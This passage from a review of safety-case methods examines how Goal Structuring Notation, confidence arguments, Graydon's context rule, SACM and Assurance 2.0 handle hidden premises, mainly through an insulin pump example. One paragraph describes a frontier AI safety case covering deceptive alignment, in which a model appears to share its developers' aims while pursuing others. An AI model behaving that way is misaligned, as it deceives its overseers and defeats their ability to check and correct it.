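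Leveson's evidence on railways, another industry that uses safety cases, was no better. She told the mailing list that rail did not seem to have an exceptionally low accident rate, because she had heard about many serious accidents in the past year. News of accidents can't establish a rate without the number of journeys, or show what the rate would have been without safety cases. Neither side has good enough figures to say whether safety cases raise or lower accident rates.

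### Changing the process and keeping the notation

Hawkins (2025) accepts that confirmation bias, late assurance and paperwork are real problems but doesn't think they call for new notations or tools. His method instead requires the author, after drafting each level of the argument, to look for ways it could be wrong, choose a response to each, and carry out those responses before drafting the next level. People outside the team review the result, and the operator keeps checking it once the system is in use.

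He illustrates this with an insulin infusion pump. The draft argument rests on a hazard log with three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The author then challenges the draft. The manufactured pump may differ from the design document, users may modify it or ignore the user's guide, and the hazard log may be incomplete. There is also counter-evidence, since earlier pumps caused allergic reactions to their materials and the log has no entry for allergies.

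The author adds allergic reaction to the log and a claim about it to the argument. To address the general worry about completeness, the author also argues that qualified people followed a rigorous process to find the hazards, and sets up a way for users to report new ones. Auditors will check whether people follow the user's guide, but the audit reports will not exist until the pump is in use.

In this example the method improves on an unsupported assumption that all hazards are known, because it makes the author question whether the log is complete and provides a way to learn of omissions later. But the allergy was discovered because somebody knew about earlier pumps. Without that knowledge, the separate argument about process would have looked much the same, and could have reassured a reader that an incomplete log was complete.

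Whoever writes the argument is also its first critic and decides which challenges are significant enough to record. One challenge is that users might modify the pump. Part of the answer is that the development team does not believe there is a credible way to do this. The team also has tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof, which are much better evidence. Someone worried about confirmation bias would want an outsider to try to modify the pump.

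Hawkins does require independent review, and advises keeping a record of defeated challenges so readers can see that the author identified and addressed them. Assurance 2.0, an earlier approach to safety cases, also makes recorded doubts a standard part of the argument. Hawkins's pump example is a simplified illustration, and he leaves trials on complex systems and trials by independent developers to future work. So there is no evidence yet that people using the method find more false premises than people who don't.

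### How often safety arguments contain fallacies

Leveson writes in her slides that most of the safety cases she has seen in the safety literature are "incorrect". She has long experience, but this is her impression rather than a count.

William Greenwell and colleagues looked at the question more systematically. In an early version of *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight describe a case study of three industrial safety cases, in which they judged the frequency of fallacies to be "significant". A fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, such as drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence or leaving out something important. In the 2006 paper of the same title, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues warn that such fallacies may undermine a system's safety claims.

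Three cases are enough to show that the problem exists in industry, but not how common it is. Even if all three contained fallacies and the researchers had picked them at random, the share of all safety cases with fallacies could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to nearly 100%.

Fallacies are also only part of what worries Leveson. For example, the false statement about when the Nimrod's hot-air duct was in use was a bad premise, not a mistake in reasoning. A reviewer who checks only the logic can't find such an error, so a count of fallacies tends to understate how often safety arguments go wrong. However, a system may be safe even if the argument for its safety is fallacious.

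### Whether safety cases work

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. All three work at York, where GSN originated, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, drew only on published literature and interviews, and the literature contained very little systematic research. They consider reports on large projects that used safety cases to be detailed anecdotes. Sujan and colleagues (2016), who compared practice across industries, also mention studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a tool of regulatory oversight.

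The same lack of evidence affects most other safety activities, including the prescriptive standards that some critics prefer. Habli and colleagues therefore think it more useful to ask whether and when safety cases do better than the alternatives. They rule out the possibility that safety cases have no effect, because safety cases take money and attention that would otherwise go to something else.

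They sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the documents required by DO-178C, the standard for such software. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood how software could contribute to hazards, then check whether software caused fewer safety incidents over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would make very little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, but would reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If so, much of the disagreement between Leveson and her critics may come from having different systems in mind.

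Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would pay for such a study. They think it more practical to observe single projects closely, even though one project can't provide a controlled comparison. Researchers also lack basic facts about safety engineers' daily work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) noted how little anyone knew about safety experts' views of the benefits and difficulties. Osborne and colleagues (2024) were still proposing a process for describing safety engineers' work, arguing that researchers should understand it before they try to change it.

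## The insulin pump argument and its separate argument for confidence

Hawkins had used an insulin pump as an example in an earlier proposal that did add to the notation. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, suggested that engineers write two linked arguments for each system: a safety argument, which explains how the design controls each hazard, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

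They thought that writers who put everything into one argument tend to include anything that might bear on safety. A claim that the pump sounds an alarm when it runs out of insulin may then sit beside a claim that the testers were well trained. The argument grows until readers can't see which steps are missing. Under the new rule, every goal in the safety argument has to be a claim about the system or its parts, with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard, so the testers' training belongs in the confidence argument.

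Hawkins and colleagues define an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. A report of successful software tests can leave several such gaps, because the testers may have chosen poor test cases, tested the wrong version or corrupted the results before anyone analysed them. Every safety argument has assurance deficits, so the aim is to find them and decide which to tolerate.

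### The pump and what the author attaches to it

The top claim is "Insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use". The strategy is to address the credible hazards one by one, which gives five goals. Each goal is a claim that the design adequately mitigates one risk: low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), high blood sugar (hyperglycaemia), electric shock, infection, or an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

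The author also attaches four context elements, and each of them brings in a premise:

| Context element | What the author takes for granted | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pump design documents | They describe the pump accurately. | The real pump differs from the documents. |
| List of credible hazards | It is complete and correct. | It omits a hazard or defines one badly. |
| Patient types and places of use | The details are accurate. | Patients use the pump somewhere unexpected. |
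| Definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use" | They suit the claim. | A hospital uses the pump in an unplanned way. |

In an ordinary GSN diagram, all four would look like background information. The hazard list depends on the same premise as the control-system example, where the author simply assumed that "All hazards have been identified". That premise is hard to satisfy even in this small example. The hazard log in Hawkins's 2025 paper, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, has no entry for electric shock even after Hawkins adds allergic reactions. Both lists are simplified illustrations, but the difference between them shows how easily a plausible list can omit a hazard.

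### What an argument asserts

Hawkins and colleagues observe that an author asserts something with every link in the diagram, as well as in the boxes. There are three kinds of assertion:

- An asserted inference is that the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one.
- An asserted context is that a context element or an assumption is right for the part of the argument it applies to.
- An asserted solution is that the evidence is enough to support the claim above it.

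The author marks an assertion with an assurance claim point, a small named black rectangle on the link, and writes a confidence argument for that assertion. If the assertion concerns context or evidence, the confidence argument has to address whether the context or evidence is appropriate and trustworthy. Suppose the author cites stress tests to show that a component can withstand its operating forces. The tests are appropriate if this type of testing can establish that claim, and trustworthy if the testers followed the procedure.

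The pump diagram has five claim points at the top level, one for each context element and one for the inference from the hazards to the safety of the pump. Hawkins and colleagues consider the confidence argument for this inference simple to construct, because safety engineers widely accept arguing for safety hazard by hazard. That acceptance only modestly supports the inference here. If the highest acceptable chance of serious harm is 1 in 10,000 a year, and each of the five hazards only just meets that limit, the pump's total risk could be about five times the limit. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that the overall risk is harder to argue about than the risk from each hazard.

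The next level down better shows what a claim point can expose. The author splits the risk of excess insulin by how the pump is delivering it: as the steady background dose, as an extra dose for a meal or a correction, or during priming, when the user prepares the pump. The author then splits the extra dose into infusions the patient commanded and those the patient did not. These two categories seem to cover everything, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest defending the inference as a tautology.

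But some pumps have Bluetooth, which an attacker could use to order a dose. The definition of "commanded" may not make clear whether that infusion counts. If the engineers analysing commanded infusions and their colleagues each assume the other group will analyse the attack, nobody does. The logic is still sound, and the gap comes entirely from the definition. A claim point on the definition gives somebody a reason to question it.

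### The pattern for a confidence argument

To justify an inference, the author has to show that it has credible support, that they have identified the assurance deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. For context and evidence, the author takes the same three steps twice, once for trustworthiness and once for appropriateness.

A remaining deficit may be acceptable if significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the safety argument's conclusion would probably survive even if the deficit concealed a problem. Suppose nobody has checked whether a piece of the pump's software can get stuck in an infinite loop. The argument's author then asks how likely such a check would be to find one. This is more manageable than searching for anything that might count against the pump, because the deficit narrows the search.

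In the text, Hawkins and colleagues describe showing both reasons for each deficit, but their diagram is labelled "at least 1-of-2", so an author can accept a deficit on one ground alone. That can be a mistake when the rest of the argument depends heavily on the premise. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hazard list omits a hazard that would seriously harm one patient in 100 each year. This adds 1 in 2,000 to a patient's expected yearly risk, which is five times a limit of 1 in 10,000, even though many people would call a 5% chance unlikely.

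All of this reasoning is qualitative. Hawkins and colleagues leave putting numbers on confidence to people who think it would be useful.

### Following the design documents to the end

The paper works through part of one confidence argument, for the claim point on the design documents, and gives the claim point on the hazard list two sentences. That is reasonable in a short illustration, but the hazard list is probably the more dangerous of the two premises.

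Hawkins and colleagues consider two deficits in trustworthiness. The word processor may have corrupted the design document, or the author may have cited the wrong version of it. They develop only the first. They cite the lack of field reports of problems with the word processor as evidence against corruption. They also argue that the safety argument is not very sensitive to corruption, because engineers will test and analyse the pump as built and would notice a defect in the document.

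Whether the testers would notice the error depends on where they get their expected results. Suppose the document should limit a single dose to 2.5 units of insulin, but the decimal point is missing, so the engineers build a pump that delivers up to 25 units. If the testers take the limit from the same document, the pump passes. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share an underlying deficit, and their own example needs that check.

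On appropriateness, the deficit is that patients may alter their pumps, so that even an accurate design document no longer describes the device in use. Two claims support accepting this deficit:

- "Patient group is generally considered responsible and there are no reports of patient tampering".
- Consistency and reasonableness checks inside the pump would reveal tampering "with a high probability".

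The branch stops there, with no evidence beneath either claim.

The claim about patients is weak. It leaves out who considers them responsible, and a responsible patient may still alter a pump, perhaps to try to control their blood sugar better. The lack of reports is weak evidence unless somebody was looking for alterations. If 1,000 patients use similar pumps and every alteration would lead to a report, the lack of reports suggests that at most about 0.3% of patients alter them, by the usual 3/*n* rule. If only one alteration in ten leads to a report, the limit rises to 3%. The pump is also hypothetical, so any reports must come from other models, whose owners may have had less reason to alter them.

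The claim about the checks is better because engineers can test it. They could alter some pumps in the ways patients might and count how often the alarm sounds. They would need to include alterations that disable the alarm, since the checks are part of the device that the patient has changed. The claim also seems to belong in the safety argument rather than the confidence argument. Detecting tampering and warning the patient reduces a risk directly, and the paper's own rule assigns such claims to the safety argument. A reviewer who read only that argument could miss a protective feature on which the pump's safety partly depends.

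So the method makes the premise about tampering explicit, and readers can then ask these questions about it. The original diagram only had a box labelled "Pump design documentation", which would have led few readers to think about patients altering their pumps. But in the example, the premise was still accepted on poor grounds, and nothing in the pattern prevents this.

### Four ways to reduce a deficit

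An author who is not satisfied with the answer about tampering has four options. Hawkins and colleagues give a general example of each, and each has a counterpart for the pump:

- Change the design. Their example is a hardware backup for software that engineers can't verify well enough. The manufacturer of the pump could seal the case and make the pump stop safely if anyone opens it.
- Change how people use the system, for example by limiting the conditions of use. Clinics could inspect each pump at regular appointments.
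- Change the safety argument, for example by adding an independent source of evidence. The manufacturer could ask an outside laboratory to test altered pumps.
- Gather more evidence for the confidence argument, for example by testing more of the software. The manufacturer could survey patients anonymously about alterations.

Changes to the design or to how people use the pump can protect patients even if the premise is false. Tests and surveys only add to what the manufacturer knows, although bad results could lead it to change the design.

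Nobody can pursue every deficit indefinitely, so the effort spent on each should reflect the risk it poses. Experts estimate that risk by judging how the assertion could turn out false and how badly this would damage the safety argument. But they are judging the importance of something they know little about, so their estimate is likely to be worst where the gap in their knowledge is largest.

### Who chooses which premises to examine

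The top of the pump argument has five claim points, and the incomplete expansion of one hazard adds another five. If the other four hazards needed as many, the diagram would have 30 claim points before it reached any evidence. Under the paper's pattern, each of the 11 claim points on inferences needs three supporting claims, and each of the 19 on context needs six. The upper part of an argument about one small device would therefore need 147 claims about confidence.

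Hawkins and colleagues accept that covering every assertion in a large safety case may be impractical. They advise giving priority to assertions in the most significant arguments about reducing risk, and taking care over what to omit. This is sensible, but the safety case's author judges significance using the safety argument itself, so a false premise that makes a hazard look unimportant can go unchecked. For example, a false statement about the hot-air duct in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case made a fire look improbable. An engineer ranking the hazards by risk would therefore have put the fire low on the list, and might have left the statement unexamined.

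The confidence argument also has premises, including the standard claim that the author has identified the assurance deficits in an assertion. This claim has the same form as "All hazards have been identified" and is just as hard to support. Another confidence argument about it would raise the same problem. Hawkins and colleagues would let the author stop giving grounds for belief once no reasonable observer would deny that an item offers positive evidence. That is a low standard, because even the absence of tampering reports offers a little positive evidence.

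Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to construct both arguments, so Leveson's objection about confirmation bias also applies to the confidence argument. Separating the arguments should still help an outside reviewer, who can go straight to the weakest part of the confidence argument. But this helps only if the reviewer reads it, and the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off without reading the reports.

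The 2011 paper reports "preliminary experience" that separating out the confidence argument made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. It gives no measurements and doesn't report whether anyone found more false premises. Graydon, who co-wrote the paper, later objected to using context to make claims at all.

### What version 3 of the GSN standard adopted

Ten years later, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) made claim points part of the notation. A claim point can go on any link, including the link to an assumption, or on an element that refers to a document or other item. In 2011, a single claim point covered both whether the design documents were appropriate and whether they were trustworthy. Version 3 allows one on the link to the documents for the first question and another on the element itself for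 the second. As a result, the top of the pump diagram now has nine claim points instead of five.

The rules for assumptions are less clear. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides about the changes by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, also allows claim points on assumption and justification elements. The standard itself mentions only elements that refer to an item, such as solutions and context. It also still treats assumptions as deliberately unsupported, which fits awkwardly with giving one a confidence argument. In practice, an author can leave an assumption unsupported or attach support to it, and the reader can at least see which.

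Each claim point should have a confidence argument, either in the diagram or in accompanying text, but authors decide where to put the claim points. The standard's template for software arguments refers to a confidence argument for the claim that engineers have found all the ways the software may contribute to a hazard, but not for the template's assumption about the list of system hazards.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also reused the tampering branch almost word for word. The evidence is still that patients are "generally considered responsible" and that there are no reports of tampering. The group labels the example as simplified and illustrative, so it isn't endorsing the evidence. But a reader learning the notation from it would see an author accept a doubtful premise with little scrutiny.

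Version 3 introduced another notation, "dialectic", which suits this premise better. A reviewer can challenge any element or link by drawing a dashed arrow to it from a goal that makes a counter-claim or a solution that cites counter-evidence. A cross marks anything the challenge defeats. The author can then challenge the reviewer's objection, and if that succeeds, the cross moves to the objection.

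Suppose a clinic reports that a patient has altered a pump. A reviewer cites the report against the claim that there are no reports of tampering, and the claim gets a cross. Under the 2011 pattern, the tampering deficit can still be acceptable, because one of the two supporting claims is enough and the claim about the pump's internal checks still stands. The report might therefore change nothing further up the diagram, even though it should make engineers much more interested in how well the checks work.

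Under the standard, experts judge how far a defeat spreads. In one of the group's examples, a challenge defeats the reasoning beneath a goal, but the experts still consider the goal true although nothing now supports it. The group says the author must resolve this in the final version. Someone who expects the system to be safe could easily make the same judgment about a real goal. The group suggests recording the reasons for the judgment in the accompanying text.

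A finished safety case may still contain defeaters, which are recorded reasons why part of an argument might fail. These may represent residual doubts that people have examined and accepted. But authors may also move defeaters to a separate argument or hide them with software, so a regulator can't assume that a diagram without defeaters never had any. The group acknowledges that it has not clearly addressed how the new parts of the notation interact. For instance, authors have little guidance on what should happen to a safety argument when a defeater succeeds against part of its confidence argument.

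### Use since 2021

The program gsn2x, which draws GSN diagrams, supports only one of the two additions. According to its *Standard support*, it fully supports claim points, but its developers do not plan to add the notation for challenges, so users have to record objections elsewhere.

Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, returned to the pump and added operational claim points, which mark where the safety argument depends on what people will do after the design is finished. One concerns the definition of routine use. In hospitals, the supporting evidence is written procedures and audit reports. For patients at home, it is training materials and records of follow-up checks, which take place every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every 12 months for established ones.

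Follow-up checks support a premise about patients better than their reputation for being responsible does, because a check can show that a patient is using the pump wrongly and staff can then correct the problem. The checks concern routine use, but they would also give someone a chance to notice an altered pump. An established patient who altered a pump just after an appointment could still use it for almost a year before anyone saw it. Fenn and colleagues also put an operational claim point on the hazard list, so the operator has to show how it will identify new hazards. They too use illustrative examples and leave evaluation with designers and operators to future work.

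Claim points also appear in the literature on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) presents a GSN argument with the top goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazardous events. The first is that the model has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones.

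According to a caption, a claim point shows that "a claim is accompanied by a confidence assertion". Hawkins and colleagues asked for a confidence argument, which is more than an assertion, and the paper's walkthrough doesn't include one for any claim. Feakins and colleagues describe their two events as examples from among many and present the diagram as a basic illustration. A developer who used it to support a real decision would need a confidence argument for the list of hazardous events first, since the top goal covers every catastrophe and the goals beneath it cover only two events.

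## The insulin pump argument rewritten so that context makes no claims

Patrick Graydon co-authored the 2011 insulin pump paper but later objected to the way it used context. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument* (2014), he points out that GSN users disagree about what a context element means, and that the pump argument uses context in a way the GSN standard prohibits. He proposes using context only to define terms.

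### Three readings of one context element

Graydon starts with the control-system example from the first GSN standard, where a context element beside the top goal contains only the words "Control System Definition". The author could mean any of three things:

- The system that people actually operate matches the definition. This is a claim, so somebody has to check it, and the conclusion may fail if it is false.
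- The argument is about the system in the definition. This identifies the subject, so it can't be true or false.
- The definition is a document where readers can find details. The effect on the argument is unclear, because a reader could look up anything in it.

Suppose the definition describes version 2.1 of the software, but the operator has installed version 2.2. If the context element is a claim, the argument has a false premise. If it only identifies the subject, the argument may be sound, but it is about software the operator isn't running. If it only points to the document containing the definition, a reader may never open that document and notice the difference.

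Published examples don't settle which meaning is right. Tim Kelly, who set out GSN in a 1998 doctoral thesis, used one context element to define "sufficient" as meeting a target failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. That element clearly explains a word. In the control-system example, "Operating Role and Context" looks more like a pointer, since the top goal doesn't mention a role. Another of Kelly's examples attaches a list of component failure modes to a fault tree. The list shows where the tree's inputs came from, which doesn't clearly fit any of the three meanings.

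### How the pump argument relies on context

Under the first GSN standard, authors should present information "which is intended to support the validity of a claim" as a solution and may not use context for it.

The top goal of the pump argument rests on five goals, one for each listed hazard. The conclusion follows only if the list is complete, but no goal, assumption or justification states that it is, so the context element "List of credible hazards" has to supply the missing premise. Hawkins and colleagues made the same change to a simpler example in their paper. An early diagram includes the assumption "All hazards are completely and correctly identified". In a later version, that assumption is gone and the hazard list has a claim point.

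Graydon concludes that attaching context in this way makes two claims. The first is that the document is what its name suggests, here that the hazard list is a list of this pump's hazards. The second is that the document has every property the argument needs, here that the list is complete and correct. Both claims become unstated premises wherever the context applies.

Hawkins and colleagues wanted authors to defend these premises in the confidence argument for the claim point. Graydon worries that a reviewer who knows the GSN standard could read the same context element as only a definition. He imagines two reviewers who each review part of a large argument. Reviewer A examines the part with the hazard list attached, reads the element as an explanation of the term "hazard list", and sees nothing to check. Reviewer B examines a part lower down, reads the element as a claim that the list is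 complete, and assumes somebody has already checked it. Neither reviewer checks the list, and the system may go into service with a significant hazard that nobody has addressed.

Readers can also interpret a description of how people will use a system in different ways. One may read it as a limit on the situations the argument covers, while another may read it as a statement about actual use and assume that the reviewers confirmed it.

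These examples are hypothetical, so they show how a gap could arise but not how often it does. A claim point on the hazard list might also have alerted Reviewer A. But someone writing a large safety case may have to leave out some claim points, and those could include the one a reviewer needs.

### The proposed rule

Graydon would require every context element to have the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y explains what it means. Y can cite a document. Readers should understand the argument as if Y replaced X. Anything that can be true or false would have to go in another element, such as a goal, a justification or an assumption. The rule applies only to GSN, since CAE has no context element.

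Each definition applies to the element it accompanies and to everything supporting that element in the same module, a self-contained part of the argument. An author may not give a phrase two definitions in the same place or define it in terms of itself. Authors should make defined phrases visible, for instance by underlining them, and avoid definitions that readers would misunderstand because of a phrase's ordinary meaning.

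The advice about ordinary meanings matters a lot for hazard lists. Suppose an author defines "credible hazards" as "the hazards listed in the hazard log". The goal "All credible hazards are adequately managed" then sounds reassuring but covers only the hazards that somebody wrote down. The claim that the log contains all credible hazards becomes true by definition, even if the log is empty. Graydon avoids this by calling the listed hazards "identified credible hazards".

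### The pump argument before and after

| Context in the 2011 argument | What replaces it in Graydon's version |
|---|---|
| Pump design documents | A definition of "insulin pump" as the device in the design document, "as shipped to wholesalers" |
| Definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use" | Separate definitions, which cite a safety standard, the user's guide and treatment guidelines |
| Patient types and places of use | Nothing separate, though the definition of "routine use" covers the conditions that the pump treats |
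| List of credible hazards | Definitions of "hazard log" and "identified credible hazards", and a new goal, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards" |

With the definitions filled in, the top goal is that the pump, as shipped, meets the standard's definition of adequately safe when people follow the user's guide to treat the conditions in the guidelines. This wording is long, but a reader can see what the goal covers.

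Graydon also adds an intermediate goal, "All credible hazards are adequately managed". The step from this goal to the top goal requires a judgment that managing the hazards makes the pump safe enough. The step from the five goals to the intermediate goal is much more mechanical. If the log contains every credible hazard, and the five goals show that each hazard in the log is adequately managed, then all credible hazards are adequately managed. A reviewer only has to compare the five goals with the log, so Graydon doesn't think this step needs a confidence argument.

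The new goal about the hazard log needs evidence, which Graydon doesn't supply because his aim is to show the structure. One way to get some would be to have two teams look for hazards separately. Suppose one team finds five, the other finds four, and three are on both lists. Together they have found six. If the teams worked independently, a standard estimate of the total is 5 × 4 / 3, or about 6.7, which suggests they may have missed one. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, as people with similar training might. This evidence would be far from conclusive, but a reviewer could examine it.

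The new goal also breaks the 2011 paper's rule that every goal in the safety argument must be a claim about the system or its parts. "Hazard log contains all credible hazards" is a claim about a document. An author could fix this by writing "The pump has no credible hazards other than these five".

Moving the claim from the confidence argument to the main argument is still an improvement, because readers can see that a goal there is unfinished if it has nothing beneath it.

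### What the rule exposes and what it misses

The rule is good at exposing premises that look like background. The statement "System has no common mode failures" doesn't define any phrase, so an author couldn't present it as context. The author would have to make it a goal or an assumption, and a reviewer would know to question it.

But an author can also put a premise inside a definition. Suppose a context element reads "Redundant channels: two channels that fail independently". A claim about the failure rate of the "redundant channels" may then be true of channels that fit the definition, but the real channels may share a power supply and so might not fail independently. Substituting the definition into the claim makes the independence condition explicit, but the reader still has to ask whether the real system meets it.

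Graydon's own version has this problem. In 2011, the claim point on the design documents raised the question of whether patients alter their pumps. Graydon defines the pump "as shipped to wholesalers", so an altered pump seems to fall outside the argument. "Routine use" means following the user's guide, so the argument doesn't cover patients who ignore the guide. The top goal could therefore be true even if many patients altered or misused their pumps and some came to harm.

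Whoever approves the pump then has to assume that patients will mostly stay within these limits. The 2011 diagram had claim points where an author could defend that assumption. Graydon removes them, because a definition can't be true or false and so needs no confidence argument. He should probably have added a goal about how patients actually use the pump.

The rule also doesn't require support for openly declared assumptions. An author could move "Hazard log contains all credible hazards" from its rectangle into an oval marked A and still meet every condition. The argument would then have the same weakness as the control-system example.

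The rule also doesn't reveal missing hazards. If nobody has thought of a Bluetooth attack on the pump, the log will omit it and the rewritten diagram will look just as complete. The new goal might prompt someone to search again, but what they add will depend on what they consider "credible". Graydon's version doesn't define that word, although he advises reviewers to ask for definitions of ambiguous terms.

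### What the rule costs

The top of the pump argument grows from 11 elements to 15. Graydon considers clarity worth the extra words. He gives the example of a hazard log, which an author might use as a list of hazards, a source of information about their severity, or a sign of how the project is going. Under the rule, the author may need to reword the goals or attach the log separately for each use.

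Some of the extra work replaces work that the 2011 pattern would require. Under that pattern, the four claim points on context would need 24 supporting claims. Graydon's version needs none of these, but it does need an argument that the hazard log is complete.

Graydon also checks whether the rule would prevent authors from doing anything useful. He lists six ways people might use context: to explain terms, link to documents, assert premises, give background, record the circumstances in which they wrote the argument, and keep boxes short. He proposes other ways to do some of these, such as recording the source of a fault tree's data in a confidence argument about the tree. He doesn't think authors need a special element for general background, because it either explains what the author means or makes a claim that somebody should check.

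He found no published example whose needs his proposal fails to meet, but he admits that "very few published examples exist". He also didn't test the rule with reviewers, so the paper has no evidence on whether they would find more false premises with it.

### Uptake in GSN and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

The maintainers of GSN have not adopted the rule. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists confidence arguments and dialectic among the main categories of change, but not the meaning of context. In guidance from the same year, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group reprinted the pump argument with the hazard list still attached as context and a claim point used to address the list's completeness.

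Graydon's idea has had more success in the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), a software modelling consortium. SACM defines the parts of an assurance case and how they connect, so that engineering tools can process assurance cases. It also has its own graphical notation.

In April 2026, Robert Martin of MITRE, a US research organisation, asked for SACM to support Graydon's notion of context, according to the issue list for OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*. Draft text for OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4* cites the 2014 paper and adopts nearly all of its conditions. Its example is also about an insulin pump, and explains "routine" as use that complies with the user guide.

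The draft is looser than Graydon's rule in one respect. An author may leave the explanation blank and cite something else, such as a document. Readers then interpret the phrase "in the context of" the cited material. They at least know which phrase the document is supposed to explain, but they have to work out which part of the document matters. This brings back some of the ambiguity that Graydon wanted to remove.

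The new text is also in a chapter marked "informative", which normally means that tools can comply with the standard without following it. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.4 as a beta, published in September 2026 for information only. Version 2.3, from October 2023, is still the formal version.

That version treats the link between a claim and its context as an assertion that can be true or false, which is closer to the 2011 paper than to Graydon's rule. But OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3* does give authors a way to show how each claim stands, by choosing one of six labels. Four of them concern support:

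- "Asserted" is the default. Readers can expect the author to provide support.
- "Needs support" means that the author has yet to provide further argument or evidence.
- "Assumed" means that the author has deliberately left the claim unsupported.
- "Axiomatic" means that the author considers the claim true without further argument.

One of the other two labels marks a claim that counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated. The other marks a claim that takes its status from another claim it cites.

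The labels could make weak premises much easier to find, because a program could list every assumed or axiomatic claim in a large safety case, along with every asserted claim that has nothing beneath it. A regulator could start with that list instead of searching the diagram for ovals. But authors choose the labels, and a confident author could mark "All hazards have been identified" as axiomatic.

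A claim can also have only one label at a time. If new evidence defeats an assumption, changing its label from "assumed" to "defeated" removes the record that the author had left it unsupported. Martin has asked OMG to take "defeated" off the list, because whether a claim has been defeated is a separate question from how its author declared it.

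## Assurance 2.0: turning hidden conditions into claims

Graydon's rule and the SACM labels help readers find premises that an author has written down, but a step in a safety argument can also depend on conditions the author never stated. Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard, and John Rushby of the American research institute SRI International designed Assurance 2.0 partly to make such conditions explicit. The method builds on Claims-Arguments-Evidence.

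Most safety arguments are inductive, but Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the higher one. Making a step deductive usually requires an extra claim, which they call a side-claim.

### The software-testing example

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a paper they call a manifesto, use the claim that a software test process is sound. Three subclaims support it:

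- The test oracle is sound. An oracle is whatever decides if the software's output in a test was correct.
- The test procedure is sound.
- The software that the engineers tested is the actual software.

All three could arguably be true of a misleading test. For example, the engineers might run the right software on a desktop computer ten times faster than the product's processor, and so miss a fault that appears only when a calculation finishes late.

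The author therefore adds a side-claim that these three conditions cover every threat to sound testing. Bloomfield and Rushby say the side-claim needs evidence from something "akin to hazard analysis". The engineers would look for ways a test process can give misleading results, much as they would look for ways a machine can injure someone. They might then think of the desktop computer and add a fourth subclaim about hardware.

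Bloomfield and Rushby prefer that specialists do this work once, in a separate "theory" of sound testing that many assurance cases can reuse. A shared theory should get more scrutiny than an argument written for one project. But if its authors overlook a threat, every case that relies on it will have the same gap.

### The logical form

Let S1, S2 and S3 stand for the subclaims, W for the side-claim and C for the parent claim. The step then asserts:

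(W and S1 and S2 and S3) implies C

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that this is equivalent to saying that if W is true, the three subclaims together imply C. Logically, the side-claim is just another premise. They draw it separately because the subclaims describe the test process, while the side-claim states that the list of subclaims is good enough.

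If W is false, C may still be true, since the tests on the desktop computer may not have missed anything. Concluding that C is false would be a fallacy, so C becomes "unsupported". A parent claim counts as true only if all its subclaims and its side-claim count as true, so one unsupported side-claim near the bottom of an argument leaves the top claim unsupported.

### Five kinds of step

Authors may use only five kinds of step, called building blocks. A block doesn't always need a side-claim, but most have one:

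| Block | What the step does | What the side-claim has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts, such as hazards, components or periods of time | The parts cover everything, and what holds for each part holds for the whole |
| Substitution | Moves from a claim about one property or model to a claim about another | The theory that connects the two is valid and applies here |
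| Concretion | Replaces a general claim with a precise one | The precise claim is enough to establish the general one |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | The method of calculation is valid for this use |
| Evidence incorporation | Turns an item of evidence into a claim about what someone measured | The evidence is what it appears to be, such as a report on the right version |

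Bloomfield and Rushby explain the conditions for decomposition most fully and say that other side-claims depend on how the author uses the block. The entries for concretion and evidence incorporation are therefore partly inferences from the logical form.

For a decomposition over hazards, the side-claim must be that the engineers have identified all the hazards and that the argument covers them "both individually and in combination". The control-system example's assumption, "All hazards have been identified", includes only the first condition. The insulin pump also needs the second, because its total risk can be too high even if each hazard meets its limit.

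Substitution often connects a test result to a claim about reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby start with the claim that a system "Passed N tests" and note that almost any system can do this eventually. A system that fails every second test will pass 1,000 tests after about 2,000 attempts. They change the claim to *N* successes in a row, with no failures outside that run. By the usual 3/*n* rule, 1,000 successes would suggest that the system fails on at most about 0.3% of demands. That conclusion depends on the tests resembling real use, which the author has to state in the side-claim about the statistical model.

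### What the method requires of assumptions

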